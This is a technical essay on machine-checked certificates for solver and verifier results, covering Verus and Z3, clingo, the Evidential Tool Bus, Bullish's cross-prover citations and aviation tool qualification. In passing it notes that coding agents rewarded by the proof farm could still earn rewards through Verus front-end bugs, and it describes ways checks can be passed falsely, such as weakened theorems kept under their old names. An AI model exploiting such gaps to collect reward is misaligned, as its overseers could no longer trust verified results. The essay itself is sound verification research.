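The certificate starts with the three conditions. An equality step then adds that if a equals b, p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value. Since p(a) is true, p(b) must be true, which contradicts the third condition. Purely logical steps carry hints, as in LRAT, and linear arithmetic steps use the weighted sums of the Farkas lemma.

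When the modified Z3 can't justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails its check. The checker starts at the final contradiction and follows the hints backwards. Every step it reaches must pass, but a bad step that the contradiction doesn't use has no effect on the result.

Queries about fixed-width numbers take a different route. An Isabelle program turns each query into a SAT formula, the SAT solver CaDiCaL refutes it, and a verified LRAT checker checks the refutation. This route also handles floating-point numbers, but only with rounding to the nearest value. The route has no second checker.

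### Certificates for answer-set programs

The third kind of solver handles answer-set programs, which describe a problem by rules. It looks for an answer set, which is a set of facts that the rules support without circularity. If the only rules are "a if b" and "b if a", neither a nor b is in an answer set, because each is supported only by the other.

Security researchers have used such programs to search for attacks on protocols. People can inspect an attack that the solver finds, but they can't inspect an answer that no attack exists or that no cheaper set of countermeasures exists. The agents therefore modified the solver clingo to write certificates for both kinds of answer, which increased solving time by about 16%.

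Philipp ran the modified solver 16,015 times on about 3,400 programs with 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs it wrote no proof because the proof format didn't support the settings, and 31 others produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the remaining 15,662. Around 6,800 of the runs only found an answer set, which is easy to confirm without special tools. The agents also used these families of programs as an acceptance test during development, so the high success rate is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on unfamiliar programs.

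### Removing Z3 from the trust in Verus

The Rust checkers depend on Verus for their proofs, and Verus depends on Z3. A bug in Z3 could therefore lead Verus to approve a faulty checker, which might then accept faulty certificates from Z3.

To break this circle, a program runs Verus with the modified Z3, collects every query and certificate, and gives them to both SMT checkers. The Rust checker's approval alone would prove little, because its own correctness is in question, but the Isabelle reference checker's proof depends on neither Verus nor Z3. A query counts as certified only if both checkers accept it, or if the separate route for fixed-width numbers does.

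The 3,726 queries came from 20 Rust packages, called crates. All passed, 3,710 with both checkers and 16 by the separate route. The last column of the table includes a check on Verus's translation as well as on Z3's answers.

| Source | Queries | Verus's own time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
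| 17 example crates | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

In total, checking took about as long as verification, but only because Verus took over 21 minutes to verify the SMT checker. For the other 19 crates together, checking took about five times as long as verification, but still only ten minutes on a laptop.

The 100% figure calls for more caution, because about 95% of the queries came from the farm's own three checkers. Of the example crates, nine came from Philipp's earlier Verus tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. A test on large outside projects, such as those Shah and colleagues used for Sundance, would be much more informative.

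### Checking each translation

A certified answer is worthless if Verus asked Z3 the wrong question. Suppose a program starts with x at least 0, adds 1 to x, and then claims that x is above 0. A formula has no notion of before and after, so the translator must give the old and new values different names:

x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ = x₀ + 1, x₁ ≤ 0

No numbers satisfy these conditions, so the claim holds. If a bug made the translator use one name for both values, the middle condition would become x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. Z3 would then correctly return "unsatisfiable" whatever the claim was, and its certificate would pass every check.

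*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed leaving the compiler unproved and verifying, after each run, that its output correctly implements the program it received. This approach suits software that changes often, because a new version of the compiler needs no new proof as long as its output still passes the check.

Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)*, applied the idea to Boogie, the program that produces Dafny's solver queries. They considered it impractical to verify Boogie itself, which has over 30,000 lines of C# and more than 5,000 changes in its history. Instead, their version writes an Isabelle proof for each run, showing that the original procedure is correct if the final formula holds. The proof covers how Boogie removes loops, renames variables and constructs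 the formula. It doesn't cover the solver's answer, and the method supports only part of the Boogie language.

Verus translates Rust through two intermediate languages before it writes a query. Philipp's agents defined the meaning of the second, AIR, in Isabelle and proved that if the formula built from an AIR program holds, no run of the program reaches a false claim. A validator then rebuilds the formula from Verus's log and compares it with the query that Z3 received, ignoring differences in names. The validator writes out the text it validated, and the SMT checkers certify exactly that text, so that the validator and the checkers can't approve slightly different queries.

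The proof has a gap at this join. One theorem assumes that the query is unsatisfiable, and the SMT checkers' theorem establishes it, but no machine has checked that the second theorem's conclusion matches the first's assumption. Daggitt and colleagues criticised the differential-logic work for a similar pen-and-paper join.

The steps from Rust to AIR remain unvalidated, but work on another verifier suggests that they can be validated. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) describes software that writes an Isabelle proof for each translation from Viper, a higher-level verification language, into Boogie. To do the same for Verus, someone would first have to define the meaning of its source language mathematically.

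### Four failed reviews

The AIR specification went through six reviews before the project froze it, and four of them failed. The validator had reported complete success in every round.

The reviewers, AI agents working in separate sessions, looked for concrete counterexamples. They found false axioms that the specification allowed and a case in which it treated two different symbols as the same. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a query for which the farm reported a false result as both validated and certified. The validator and the SMT checker had split one specially written symbol differently, so they parsed the same file as two different queries.

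The agents changed the validator to split text by the same rules as the checker. They then compared how the two read a million random inputs and a million altered ones, and found no disagreement.

Philipp regards this episode as the strongest evidence for the design, because a reviewer caught an error that the agents' tests had missed. But if four reviews of one specification found serious errors, two clean reviews don't rule out more, especially when the same AI model wrote and reviewed the specification.

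The agents' original tests for the parser of fixed-width and floating-point queries had missed errors in the same way. A reviewer made 18 altered versions of the parser, and 15 passed those tests. Three of those 15 versions could have led to false verdicts, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18. Verus also approved an altered LRAT checker that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The checking was correct, but the Verus proof hadn't covered the final message. The agents extended the Verus proof to cover which message the program chooses, but not the code that prints it.

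### Errors in solvers and proof checkers

Philipp's project also compared existing tools with its verified checkers, other solvers and exhaustive searches of small cases. These comparisons found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. The table gives the status of each error report on 21 November 2026, three days after Philipp sent most of them.

| Program | Error | Response |
|---|---|---|
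| lrat-check, distributed with drat-trim | Accepts a final contradiction with no steps to support it | Earlier report with a proposed fix |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | Draws a conclusion from "x or not x", which is always true | Confirmed, absent from the development version |
| drat-trim | Misreads numbers that begin with a zero | No answer |
| Z3 | Wrong answers about finite sets and, with unusual settings, whole-number division | Three reports closed, two with a fix |
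| clasp, the search engine in clingo | Reports no answer set or a wrong optimum | Fixed |
| Boolector, Bitwuzla | Misread definitions made side by side | Fixed in a newer Bitwuzla; Boolector is no longer maintained |
| Sundance | Ignores commands that withdraw conditions | Fix planned |

The checker errors are the most surprising, since a checker exists only to reject bad proofs. In one case, a formula requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, and the second condition appears in the file as −010. Under an old programming convention, a leading zero marks a number in base 8, where 10 means eight. So drat-trim read the condition as "x₈ is false" and confirmed a contradiction that wasn't there. Using drat-trim only to add hints to a proof is still safe.

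Z3's set error occurs when B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0, and the union of B with itself must have four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". An earlier change to Z3, *Fix set.size soundness*, had repaired a related error in which Z3 accepted that the union of {1} and {2} has one member. Philipp found the new error in a version that already included the recent repairs to finite sets.

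Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for fixed-width numbers, mishandled scripts like "let a be 5 and b be a". Under the SMT standard, b takes the value that a had before this line. Boolector gave b the value 5, and Bitwuzla made the same mistake in some more complicated cases. Either solver could then report that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

None of these errors could have affected the 3,726 certified queries, because Verus doesn't produce queries of these kinds. But the errors could affect a program that writes its own solver queries.

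### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Philipp got Sundance, the proof-writing SMT solver of Shah and colleagues, to give a wrong answer with a correct proof.

SMT scripts can add conditions temporarily. The command "push" opens a scope, and "pop" closes it and withdraws every condition added inside. The following script uses both:

1. Declare a whole number x.
2. Push.
3. Require x = 1.
4. Pop.
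5. Require x = 2.
6. Ask whether the conditions have a solution.

At step 6 only x = 2 is in force, so the right answer is "satisfiable". Sundance ignored the push and pop commands and collected both x = 1 and x = 2. It answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a proof that the two conditions contradict each other. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted this proof because the formula it received has no solution, but that formula was not the one in the script.

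To prevent this error, the checker has to read the original script itself and confirm that every condition the proof uses is in force at the time of the query. Even a better proof checker can't prevent the error if it takes the problem from the solver. Philipp's SMT checkers read the script and check the conditions. A certificate for the script above would have to cite x = 1, which step 4 withdrew, so the checkers would report that the proof holds only relative to an extra assumption. The farm never counts such a verdict as certified.

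The LRAT checker has a similar link to its input file. The Verus proof establishes that

if the checker accepts, the bytes of the file encode a formula, and that formula has no solution

This theorem covers the reading of the file as well as the proof, a link that Marabou's certificates lack. But it starts from the file that the checker receives, so it can't show that somebody upstream wrote the right file. If a user passes Sundance's own formula to the LRAT checker, the guarantee no longer extends to the script.

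Binding a certificate to its input also makes the checker's parser part of the trusted base. If the parser misread "pop", the checker would make the same mistake as Sundance. The project therefore has two separate parsers for Verus's queries and compares their results, which matched on about 6,200 files.

### What stays trusted

With Z3, clingo and CaDiCaL out of the trusted base, the following remain:

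- the Isabelle kernel and code generator, and the compilers for both sets of checkers
- Verus's front end, which translates Rust into AIR, and its standard library
- the unverified parsers and the code that prints verdicts
- the specifications and their Verus copies
- for answer-set programs, the step that replaces general rules with specific cases before solving
- the tools that enforce the project's rules

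Philipp seeded the project with known defects. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools that enforce the rules had gaps, which the agents have since closed.

The version of Verus the project used has at least three known bugs in its front end. Two let a programmer define a type in terms of itself in a way that leads to a contradiction, and the third treats two different calculations as equal. Each lets an ordinary program "prove" something false without any visible assumption. Because the error occurs before AIR, the validator accepts the translation and the checkers correctly certify Z3's answer.

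Philipp argues that the farm's own verdicts are safe from these bugs because the checkers' code uses none of the affected features and a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepts every certificate. For SAT and answer-set proofs, the second check happens only if the user runs both checkers. That check doesn't help someone who uses the farm to check a different Verus program, because Isabelle then confirms the answer to a query that was already wrong. Philipp proposes using the farm to reward coding agents during training, since an agent couldn't earn a reward through a solver bug. It might still earn one through a front-end bug.

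The specifications are harder to check than any of the code. The project found mistakes even in the published SMT standard, including a misplaced bracket in the definition of one operation. Philipp's earlier project had a similar problem with SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys, and every proof still passed because no specification covered their order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with existing SSH software.

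A specification can also be true but too weak. The LRAT theorem covers only accepted proofs, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. A checker that satisfies the theorem can't approve anything false, but it could still reject valid proofs in rare cases, and that fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

Almost all the agents used one model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the rest used other Claude models. Philipp's "independent" reviews ran in separate sessions, which prevents one agent from copying another's answer but doesn't stop both from misreading a standard in the same way. This matters less for proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check them by different means. But the shared model could cause common-mode failures in specifications, parsers and reviews. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair, but the project hasn't tried it.

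## Combining verdicts from many tools: the Evidential Tool Bus and a trading platform

In Philipp's project, no machine has checked the join between two theorems. A large engineering project has many such joins, often between tools with different logics, and much of its evidence isn't proof. The Evidential Tool Bus (ETB), which John Rushby of the research institute SRI International proposed in 2005, collects claims from any kind of tool and combines them by written rules. The cryptocurrency exchange Bullish described a stricter system in June 2026, in which a proof in one language can cite a theorem in another. Both depend on people to decide whether statements from different tools fit together.

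### Claims, queries and rules

Verification systems of the 1990s usually had a theorem prover at the centre, which called other tools when it needed them. Rushby (2005), in *An Evidential Tool Bus*, proposed a "federation of equals" in which the theorem prover is just another component. A user would ask for a result, and the bus would find a tool that could supply it, including tools that nobody had written yet. Each answer would come with evidence for use in an assurance case. Rushby accepted four kinds:

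- a proof that another program can check
- the tool's reputation, as in "proved by PVS" (SRI's own theorem prover)
- agreement between different tools
- a person's word, for which one of his examples was "because I say so"

Safety arguments already relied on all four. The bus would record which kind supported which claim.

Rushby (2012), in *HACMS Ground Team Integration*, described a working version. He noted that most verifications ran on one-off scripts that outsiders could hardly repeat, while a company such as Airbus may need to revisit a modified design 50 years later. The basic unit in ETB is a predicate, which is a name with arguments. This one uses the SMT solver Yices:

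YicesCheck(formula, result?)

A user sends this predicate as a query, with the question mark marking a blank. A server that has Yices runs the solver, fills in the blank and returns the claim YicesCheck(formula, "satisfiable"). ETB stores every claim in a table. It keeps the files in Git, a version-control system, and identifies each by its name and hash, so a claim about one version of a file can't be mistaken for a claim about another.

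Attaching a tool usually takes a wrapper of about a dozen lines of Python. Other predicates don't run a tool but stand for a rule, such as

prove(F, M, P) if sal_file(F) and sal_smc(F, P) and sal_deadlock_check(F, M)

The rules are written in a variant of Datalog, a language normally used to query databases. As Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*, an ETB predicate can run an outside tool, so a query can create new facts as well as look up existing ones.

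Suppose a user sends the query prove(short.sal, main, th1), which requests a proof that the model "main" in the file short.sal has the property th1. ETB finds the rule above and replaces the query with three smaller ones:

1. sal_file(short.sal) confirms that the file is in the right format.
2. sal_smc(short.sal, th1) runs a model checker, a tool that examines every state the model can reach, and confirms that the property holds.
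3. sal_deadlock_check(short.sal, main) confirms that the model never gets stuck. A stuck model has no later steps in which anything could go wrong, so it might satisfy the property for a useless reason.

Each run adds a claim to the table. Once all three claims are there, ETB adds the top claim and stores a tree that connects it to them. An auditor can follow the tree down to the three tool runs but no further. In Rushby's words, "trust bottoms out here". The table records the model checker's answer but doesn't show why it is right.

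Shankar's *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus* gives a set of rules for listing every solution of a formula. The rules get one solution from Yices, add a condition that excludes it, and repeat until Yices reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solutions are left. Whether the list is complete depends entirely on that final answer.

The rules can require more evidence where more is at stake. Rushby suggested running several SMT solvers and taking the first answer while engineers are exploring a design. For certification, he suggested requiring all the solvers to agree or using a trusted one.

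### Doubts about logic and doubts about the world

Rushby separated two kinds of doubt about a safety argument. Logic doubts concern whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubts concern whether the premises are true of the real system. In 2012 he was combining code and proofs from several teams for two vehicles, a Landshark robot and a Cadillac. A model checker can settle whether a model of the Cadillac's controller has a property, but checking that the Cadillac behaves like the model takes measurements, tests and expert judgement. Rushby's case for ETB was partly that it makes these premises visible, so people can examine them.

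Correspondence doesn't clearly belong to either group. Whether two formulas mean the same thing is a question of logic, but if they belong to different tools, neither tool can check this. The 2005 proposal would have dealt with this through a single tool-bus logic, at least as expressive as that of PVS, with each tool handling part of it. By 2012 Rushby had dropped the requirement. ETB had "no mandated logic, format, methodology", because attaching a tool had to be easy. Some tools on the bus translate between formats, but ETB doesn't verify the translations. Whoever writes a rule that combines two claims is therefore responsible for making sure the claims correspond.

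### A drone and a self-parking car

SRI's original implementation has not changed since 2016, according to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024). SRI and fortiss, a research institute in Munich, have since developed a successor, ETB2. As fortiss' *A Tool Support for Continuous Assurance Case Creation* explains, each organisation can run its own node, with databases of tools, rules and claims and a tamper-proof store for evidence. ETB2 also includes a logic of attestations for authenticating claims, and authentication matters more when several companies contribute to one argument.

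*Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied ETB2 to an industrial workflow in aviation. The work was part of a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to speed up software certification. The workflow's top rule, printed in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (Varadarajan, 2024), has nine steps. The first five model the system and run the analyses, and the sixth loads the results into a shared database. The last three add the new evidence to the assurance case, look for violated properties, and enter each violation as a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt a claim. One property is that the drone always ends its flight within range at a predefined waypoint.

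fortiss' *Case study Certibus* reports that the project integrated 12 analysis tools and over 50 evidence requirements, and tested the result on a real drone under realistic attack scenarios. It also reports a significant reduction in manual work but gives no figure.

The model checker in this workflow checks the properties on a model of the requirements, which Varadarajan calls a proxy for the implementation, rather than on the drone's code. A separate tool generates tests from the same requirements, and engineers run them on the code. Confidence that the code meets the requirements therefore depends largely on these tests, however rigorous the model checking was.

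In the second 2024 application, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, built part of an assurance case for a car that parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. The top claim, that the system is safe, requires three others:

- Engineers have validated the requirements and written them formally.
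- The object detector, path planner and controller are each safe.
- The system as a whole is safe, which includes testing it with OpenSBT, a program that searches a simulator for situations in which the car breaks a requirement.

In the demonstration, ETB2 ran one tool, OpenSBT, stored its output under a hash, and linked the output to the matching claim. Connecting all the tools for a complete assurance case remained future work.

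The study also shows what ETB2 does when someone edits the requirements. ETB2 always reruns four of the claims, including the one that turns the requirements into formal specifications. It reruns another five only if the results of those four have changed. New wording that produces the same formal specifications would therefore not trigger new simulations, which can take a lot of computation.

The published rules have a serious gap. OpenSBT outputs a list of failing tests and recordings of them. The rule for the top claim requires this list to exist but not to be empty, and the wrapper registers a claim after every run. As printed, the rules would let ETB2 derive that the car is safe even if it hit pedestrians in the simulations. The missing condition would be easy to add. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish the validity of individual claims, such as whether OpenSBT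 had found every failure.

The printed wrapper mistakenly reads the car's permitted operating conditions from the argument that holds the specifications, instead of the separate argument for those conditions. This may be only a typo in the listing, but ETB2 couldn't detect such a mistake because it never inspects a wrapper's code.

Removing evidence can also make an argument look better than it is. *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification* (2026), which treats ETB as a substantial precedent, examines whether withdrawing an observation can change the requirements that the observations must meet. For example, if a rule requires only that all simulation reports on file show no failure, deleting the reports that show failures satisfies it.

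### Citing a theorem from another prover

Bullish's system combines proofs more tightly. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes how the company applied it to two parts of its trading platform, Mercury. One is Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log identical on several servers even if some crash. The other is the arithmetic behind balances, prices and fees.

Bullish writes its specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes from step to step, and proves them with a tool called TLAPS. TLAPS can't prove some claims. For example, the engineers tried several times to restructure a step of the form "if A always holds and B always holds, then 'A and B' always holds", but couldn't get TLAPS to accept it, although Coq could prove it. The system therefore lets a TLA+ file omit a proof and cite a theorem in Coq, Lean or another tool instead.

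The citation is a tag that names a file and a theorem. Each time Bullish builds the software, the build system makes three checks:

1. The TLA+ file still contains the theorem and its tag.
2. The other prover's log shows that the cited theorem depends on no unproved assumptions, apart from a short list of permitted ones.
3. The log contains as many of these confirmations as the proof file requests.

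The checks run on every proposed change to the code, and the build fails if any of them fails. An engineer who deletes the cited theorem or leaves a gap in its proof therefore finds out immediately.

Falda writes that the build fails on any drift between the two sides, but the checks as described cover names and unproved assumptions, not the wording of the theorems. Someone could weaken a Coq theorem, prove the weaker version under the old name and pass all three checks. Storing a hash of both statements, as Vehicle does for network files, would at least alert a reviewer that one of them had changed.

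Of the 18 theorems that the Raft proof cites, 14 must pass in both Coq and Lean. Three of them must also pass in Apalache, a model checker that examines all behaviour up to a fixed number of steps. The paper overstates independence when it credits each of the 18 with three to eight "independent" confirmations, because two of the ten columns in its tally record only that other columns agree. A theorem proved only in Coq and Lean can therefore be counted as having three confirmations.

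### Twenty-six assumptions in 17 hours

The Raft proof originally contained 26 unproved assumptions. On 26 April 2026, one AI agent coordinated 20 others in a session with 17 active hours, and the count reached zero in the fourteenth active hour. Agents could propose proofs, but only the provers and the build checks could determine whether a proof was valid. Agents had to report failures, and the coordinator then tried a different tool.

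In practice, most of the successful runs used Coq. In a benchmark on the cited theorems, Coq succeeded in all 8 of its runs. Apalache succeeded in none of its 3 runs, and PRISM, a checker for systems with random behaviour, succeeded in 1 of 13. A fourth tool failed to start in all 5 of its runs because agents were editing the build scripts at the time.

The agents reached zero assumptions by having the TLA+ proof cite other proofs, many of them in Coq. Each citation adds a new assumption, made by a person, that the cited theorem means the same as the TLA+ one. A trust manifest would list the 18 citations as 18 entries. The citations are still progress, because a checked proof of a similar statement is better evidence than no proof, but their value depends on how similar the statements are.

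The paper compares the speed of this work with three baselines.

| Compared with | Time the baseline took | Claimed speed-up | Where the baseline comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist removing all 26 assumptions | 5–7 months of work | 50–60 times | The team's own estimate |
| The team's older method, per assumption | 30–40 hours | About 60 times | The team's estimate from its earlier proofs |
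| IronFleet, a verified system from Microsoft | 3.7 years of work | 453 or 635 times | IronFleet's published figure |

Falda acknowledges that the first two baselines are the team's own, and the paper invites others to repeat the experiment. The third is independent but hardly comparable, because IronFleet's researchers verified a different protocol and, unlike Bullish, connected their proof to the program that runs. The 17 hours also cover only the remaining gaps in an existing proof, which now has more than 11,000 lines. They measure elapsed time with several agents working at once, while IronFleet's figure measures human labour. The results do suggest that agents can port theorems quickly. Writing each Coq version took about half an hour, and Coq then checked it in about 34 seconds.

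### Four production bugs

The paper counts four bugs in production code. CBMC, the software verifier that also did well on neural-network code, found three of them in C libraries:

- a calculation in a memory allocator that could wrap around to a wrong value
- an operation in a web-traffic parser whose result the C standard leaves undefined
- a function that broke the rules for using its memory allocator

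Several memory-error detectors and the libraries' own random tests had missed all three.

The fourth bug affected funding, a payment that accrues on perpetual futures (contracts with no expiry date). The platform stores amounts as whole numbers on different scales, and one conversion between scales was missing. A certain order of events would have made the software charge 10¹² times too much, for example 50 billion dollars instead of 5 cents. Bullish automatically generates runtime checks from its TLA+ specifications, and one of these checks exposed the error by failing in a unit test. A similar check had caught an earlier pricing bug that isn't among the four.

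One generated check found the overcharge on ordinary test data, although Falda calls it structurally invisible to verification with a single tool. Earlier projects would have missed it because they had no specification of the arithmetic, not because they lacked a second prover. None of the four bugs was found through a cited theorem, so they are better evidence for checking real code against precise specifications than for combining logics.

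### When 2 − 3 is 0 in one tool and −1 in another

In the most informative failure at Bullish, a TLA+ statement about the logs of every pair of servers cited a Coq theorem that proved the claim only for logs with a common ancestor. The Coq proof was correct, so the citation looked sound. Apalache then found a six-step sequence that violated the TLA+ statement. The team added the missing condition to the statement, and anyone who needs the original claim now has to prove that condition separately.

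An invented example shows how a mismatch like this can arise from a single symbol. Suppose the platform must never let a balance fall below zero. An engineer writes in TLA+ that for every balance b and withdrawal w, both whole numbers from zero upwards,

b − w ≥ 0

This is false, since 2 − 3 = −1. It would be true only if the software refused withdrawals larger than the balance. An agent then translates the claim into Coq. Balances aren't supposed to be negative, so it reasonably chooses Coq's natural numbers, which start at zero. Coq's subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The same formula is now true for all b and w, and Coq proves it almost immediately.

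All three build checks would pass and the TLA+ claim would count as proved, even though a customer with 2 dollars could withdraw 3. Requiring a second proof in Lean wouldn't help if the port used Lean's natural numbers, because they follow the same convention.

Conversely, a claim that money is conserved, such as (b − w) + w = b, holds for integers but fails for natural numbers.

| Claim | Natural-number subtraction | Integer subtraction |
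|---|---|---|
| b − w ≥ 0 | Always true | False for b = 2, w = 3 |
| (b − w) + w = b | False for b = 2, w = 3 | Always true |
| Either claim, if w ≤ b | Always true | Always true |

The last row shows the fix. If w is at most b, the two kinds of subtraction give the same result, so the engineer can add this condition to both versions. The software then has to enforce the condition, a check it previously lacked. Bullish fixed its Raft statement the same way, by adding the condition under which the two versions agree.

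A tool that treats the numbers as integers would find the counterexample b = 2, w = 3 at once. That is the best argument for adding a tool with a different logic, and adding one worked in the Raft case. But Apalache is a required check for only 3 of the 18 cited theorems, and it would miss any mismatch that takes more steps to appear than it examines. Falda accepts that such tests only partly check correspondence, and names proving correspondence by machine as the main open problem.

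ETB provides less protection against this mistake. A Coq run would add one claim to the table, a run of an integer-based tool would add another, and a rule could combine them because both contain "balance never negative". ETB would store both files and both results, so an auditor could find the error by opening the files, but the tree of claims would not show that the minus sign means different things in the two tools.

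Vehicle's single specification for all its tools avoids some of this risk.

### Translating everything into one logic

A more thorough solution is to translate the proofs as well as the statements. Dedukti, a proof checker from French researchers, lets users define the logic it uses. They describe the logic of Coq, Isabelle or another prover as symbols and rules, export that prover's proofs in this form, and recheck them in Dedukti.

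The definitions travel with the proofs. Natural-number subtraction, for example, follows these rules:

- a − 0 = a
- 0 − b = 0
- (a + 1) − (b + 1) = a − b

The third rule reduces 2 − 3 to 1 − 2 and then to 0 − 1, which the second rule reduces to 0. Integer subtraction would have a different symbol and different rules, so applying a theorem about one to the other would require proving a connection between them.

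The Hets tool takes a different approach and keeps each logic separate, with defined translations between them. It builds on the theory of institutions, which describes a logic by its symbols, its sentences, its models (the situations that sentences can describe) and the rule for when a sentence is true in a model. A translation T from one logic to another must satisfy

T(s) is true in M exactly when s is true in M′

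for every sentence s of the first logic and every model M of the second, where M′ is M converted into a model of the first logic. Translating natural-number subtraction directly as integer subtraction fails this test, because "2 − 3 = 0" is true before the translation and false after it. Translating a − b as "the larger of a − b and 0" passes. The Coq theorem about balances would then become "the larger of b − w and 0 is at least 0", which is plainly useless as a safeguard.

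Both approaches take a lot of work. Somebody has to describe each logic accurately and write software to export or translate from it, and a mistake in either could affect every result that passes through. A theorem that relies on a special feature of one logic may have no counterpart in another. Even after a successful transfer, the imported definition of numbers may differ from the one in the receiving prover's library, so someone has to prove that they match. Dedukti also needs a proof to translate, so it can't use a tool that only returns "verified", whereas ETB can accept such a tool after someone writes a dozen lines of Python.

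Falda discusses a middle course that other researchers took with Bythos, which describes the meaning of TLA inside Coq. This takes more work up front, but one description then serves every theorem, so nobody has to judge each correspondence separately. Bullish chose individual citations because its claims involve time, arithmetic and probability, and Falda argues that no single description could cover them all. That may be true of the whole collection, but most of the Raft citations already go to Coq, so describing TLA+ there once could replace many of the judgements people now make by hand.

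## Qualifying a model checker or its proof checker for aircraft software

An auditor who traces a claim through ETB eventually reaches a tool run and has to decide whether to trust the tool. In civil aviation, DO-178C, the document against which regulators assess aircraft software, requires manufacturers to qualify a tool if its output replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks that output separately. Manufacturers usually do not have to qualify a compiler, because engineers test the compiled program, but they do have to qualify a tool that replaces a review.

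### Three criteria and five levels

A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool. It sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators. These tools could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate a check and could miss an error, if the manufacturer also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing other work.
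- Criterion 3 covers tools that automate a check and could miss an error, if the manufacturer claims credit only for that check.

AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* gives a program that checks source code against a coding standard as an example of criterion 3. In a hypothetical case, a proof tool shows that a program never divides by zero. If the manufacturer only skips its manual review for division by zero, criterion 3 applies. If it also drops its tests with abnormal inputs, criterion 2 applies, because it is now relying on the proof for more than the proof established.

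The criterion and the importance of the software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5. Level A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed, while a failure at level D would have minor effects. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* gives the full scheme:

| Type of tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
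|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL 1 | TQL 2 | TQL 3 | TQL 4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL 4 | TQL 4 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |

At TQL 5, the manufacturer mainly has to write down what it needs the tool to do and test that the tool does it in the manufacturer's own setup. Higher levels also cover how the developers specified, built and tested the tool. TQL 1 is roughly as demanding as writing level A software.

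A tool used only for verification never needs more than TQL 4, even for level A software. It can miss an error but can't introduce one into the software, and other reviews and tests may still catch what it misses.

The formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets manufacturers use proofs as evidence without justifying them as an alternative to the usual methods. It covers theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which calculates limits that hold for every run of a program. DO-333 also requires them to justify that the method is mathematically sound, which is separate from qualifying the program that carries it out.

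The slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* describe a typical use of a model checker. Engineers model the logic that switches an autopilot between modes, and the model checker proves that exactly one mode is active at any time. The proof is then part of the evidence that the detailed requirements comply with the general ones.

### Two ways to rely on Kind 2

Formal tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA, encouraged by the American aviation regulator (the FAA), paid for a trial. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) reports on the work, which the avionics company Rockwell Collins led with help from the University of Iowa. The team used Kind 2, a model checker for programs in Lustre, a language for control software.

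The team first prepared a qualification package for Kind 2. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* calls this a simulated qualification and makes the documents public as a model for manufacturers and regulators. The team then found it feasible for a manufacturer to leave Kind 2 unqualified and instead qualify a small program that checks the certificates Kind 2 produces.

In a parallel study that NASA describes under the same title, another team simulated the qualification of the model checker Java PathFinder and the analyser CodeHawk. The team also looked for ways to reduce the risk when manufacturers use such tools in a chain.

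### What a Kind 2 certificate contains

An invented system shows how the certificates work. It has two numbers, x and y, which both start at 1. Each step adds y to x and leaves y unchanged. The claim is that x is always above zero.

Induction on "x > 0" alone fails. If x is 1 and y is −5, x will be −4 after the next step. The system never reaches this state, but "x > 0" doesn't rule it out. Kind 2 therefore searches for a stronger statement, such as "x > 0 and y > 0", that carries over from each step to the next.

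As Mebsout and Tinelli explain in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, a certificate consists of a number k and a statement φ. Anyone can check it by proving three things:

1. φ holds during the first k steps.
2. Whenever φ holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one.
3. φ implies the original claim.

In the example, k is 1 and φ is "x > 0 and y > 0". Kind 2 runs several search methods at once, but the certificate has the same form whichever one succeeds, so the checker needs no code for any of them.

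Kind 2 shortens its certificates before outputting them. In one test it removed 236 of the 243 statements in φ, and in another it reduced k from 36 to 2.

An SMT solver can prove the three points, but then the manufacturer has to trust the solver. Kind 2 therefore has CVC4, the solver whose soundness bugs came up earlier, output a proof of each point. The LFSC checker, which has 5,300 lines of C++ and uses 444 lines of proof rules, then checks these proofs.

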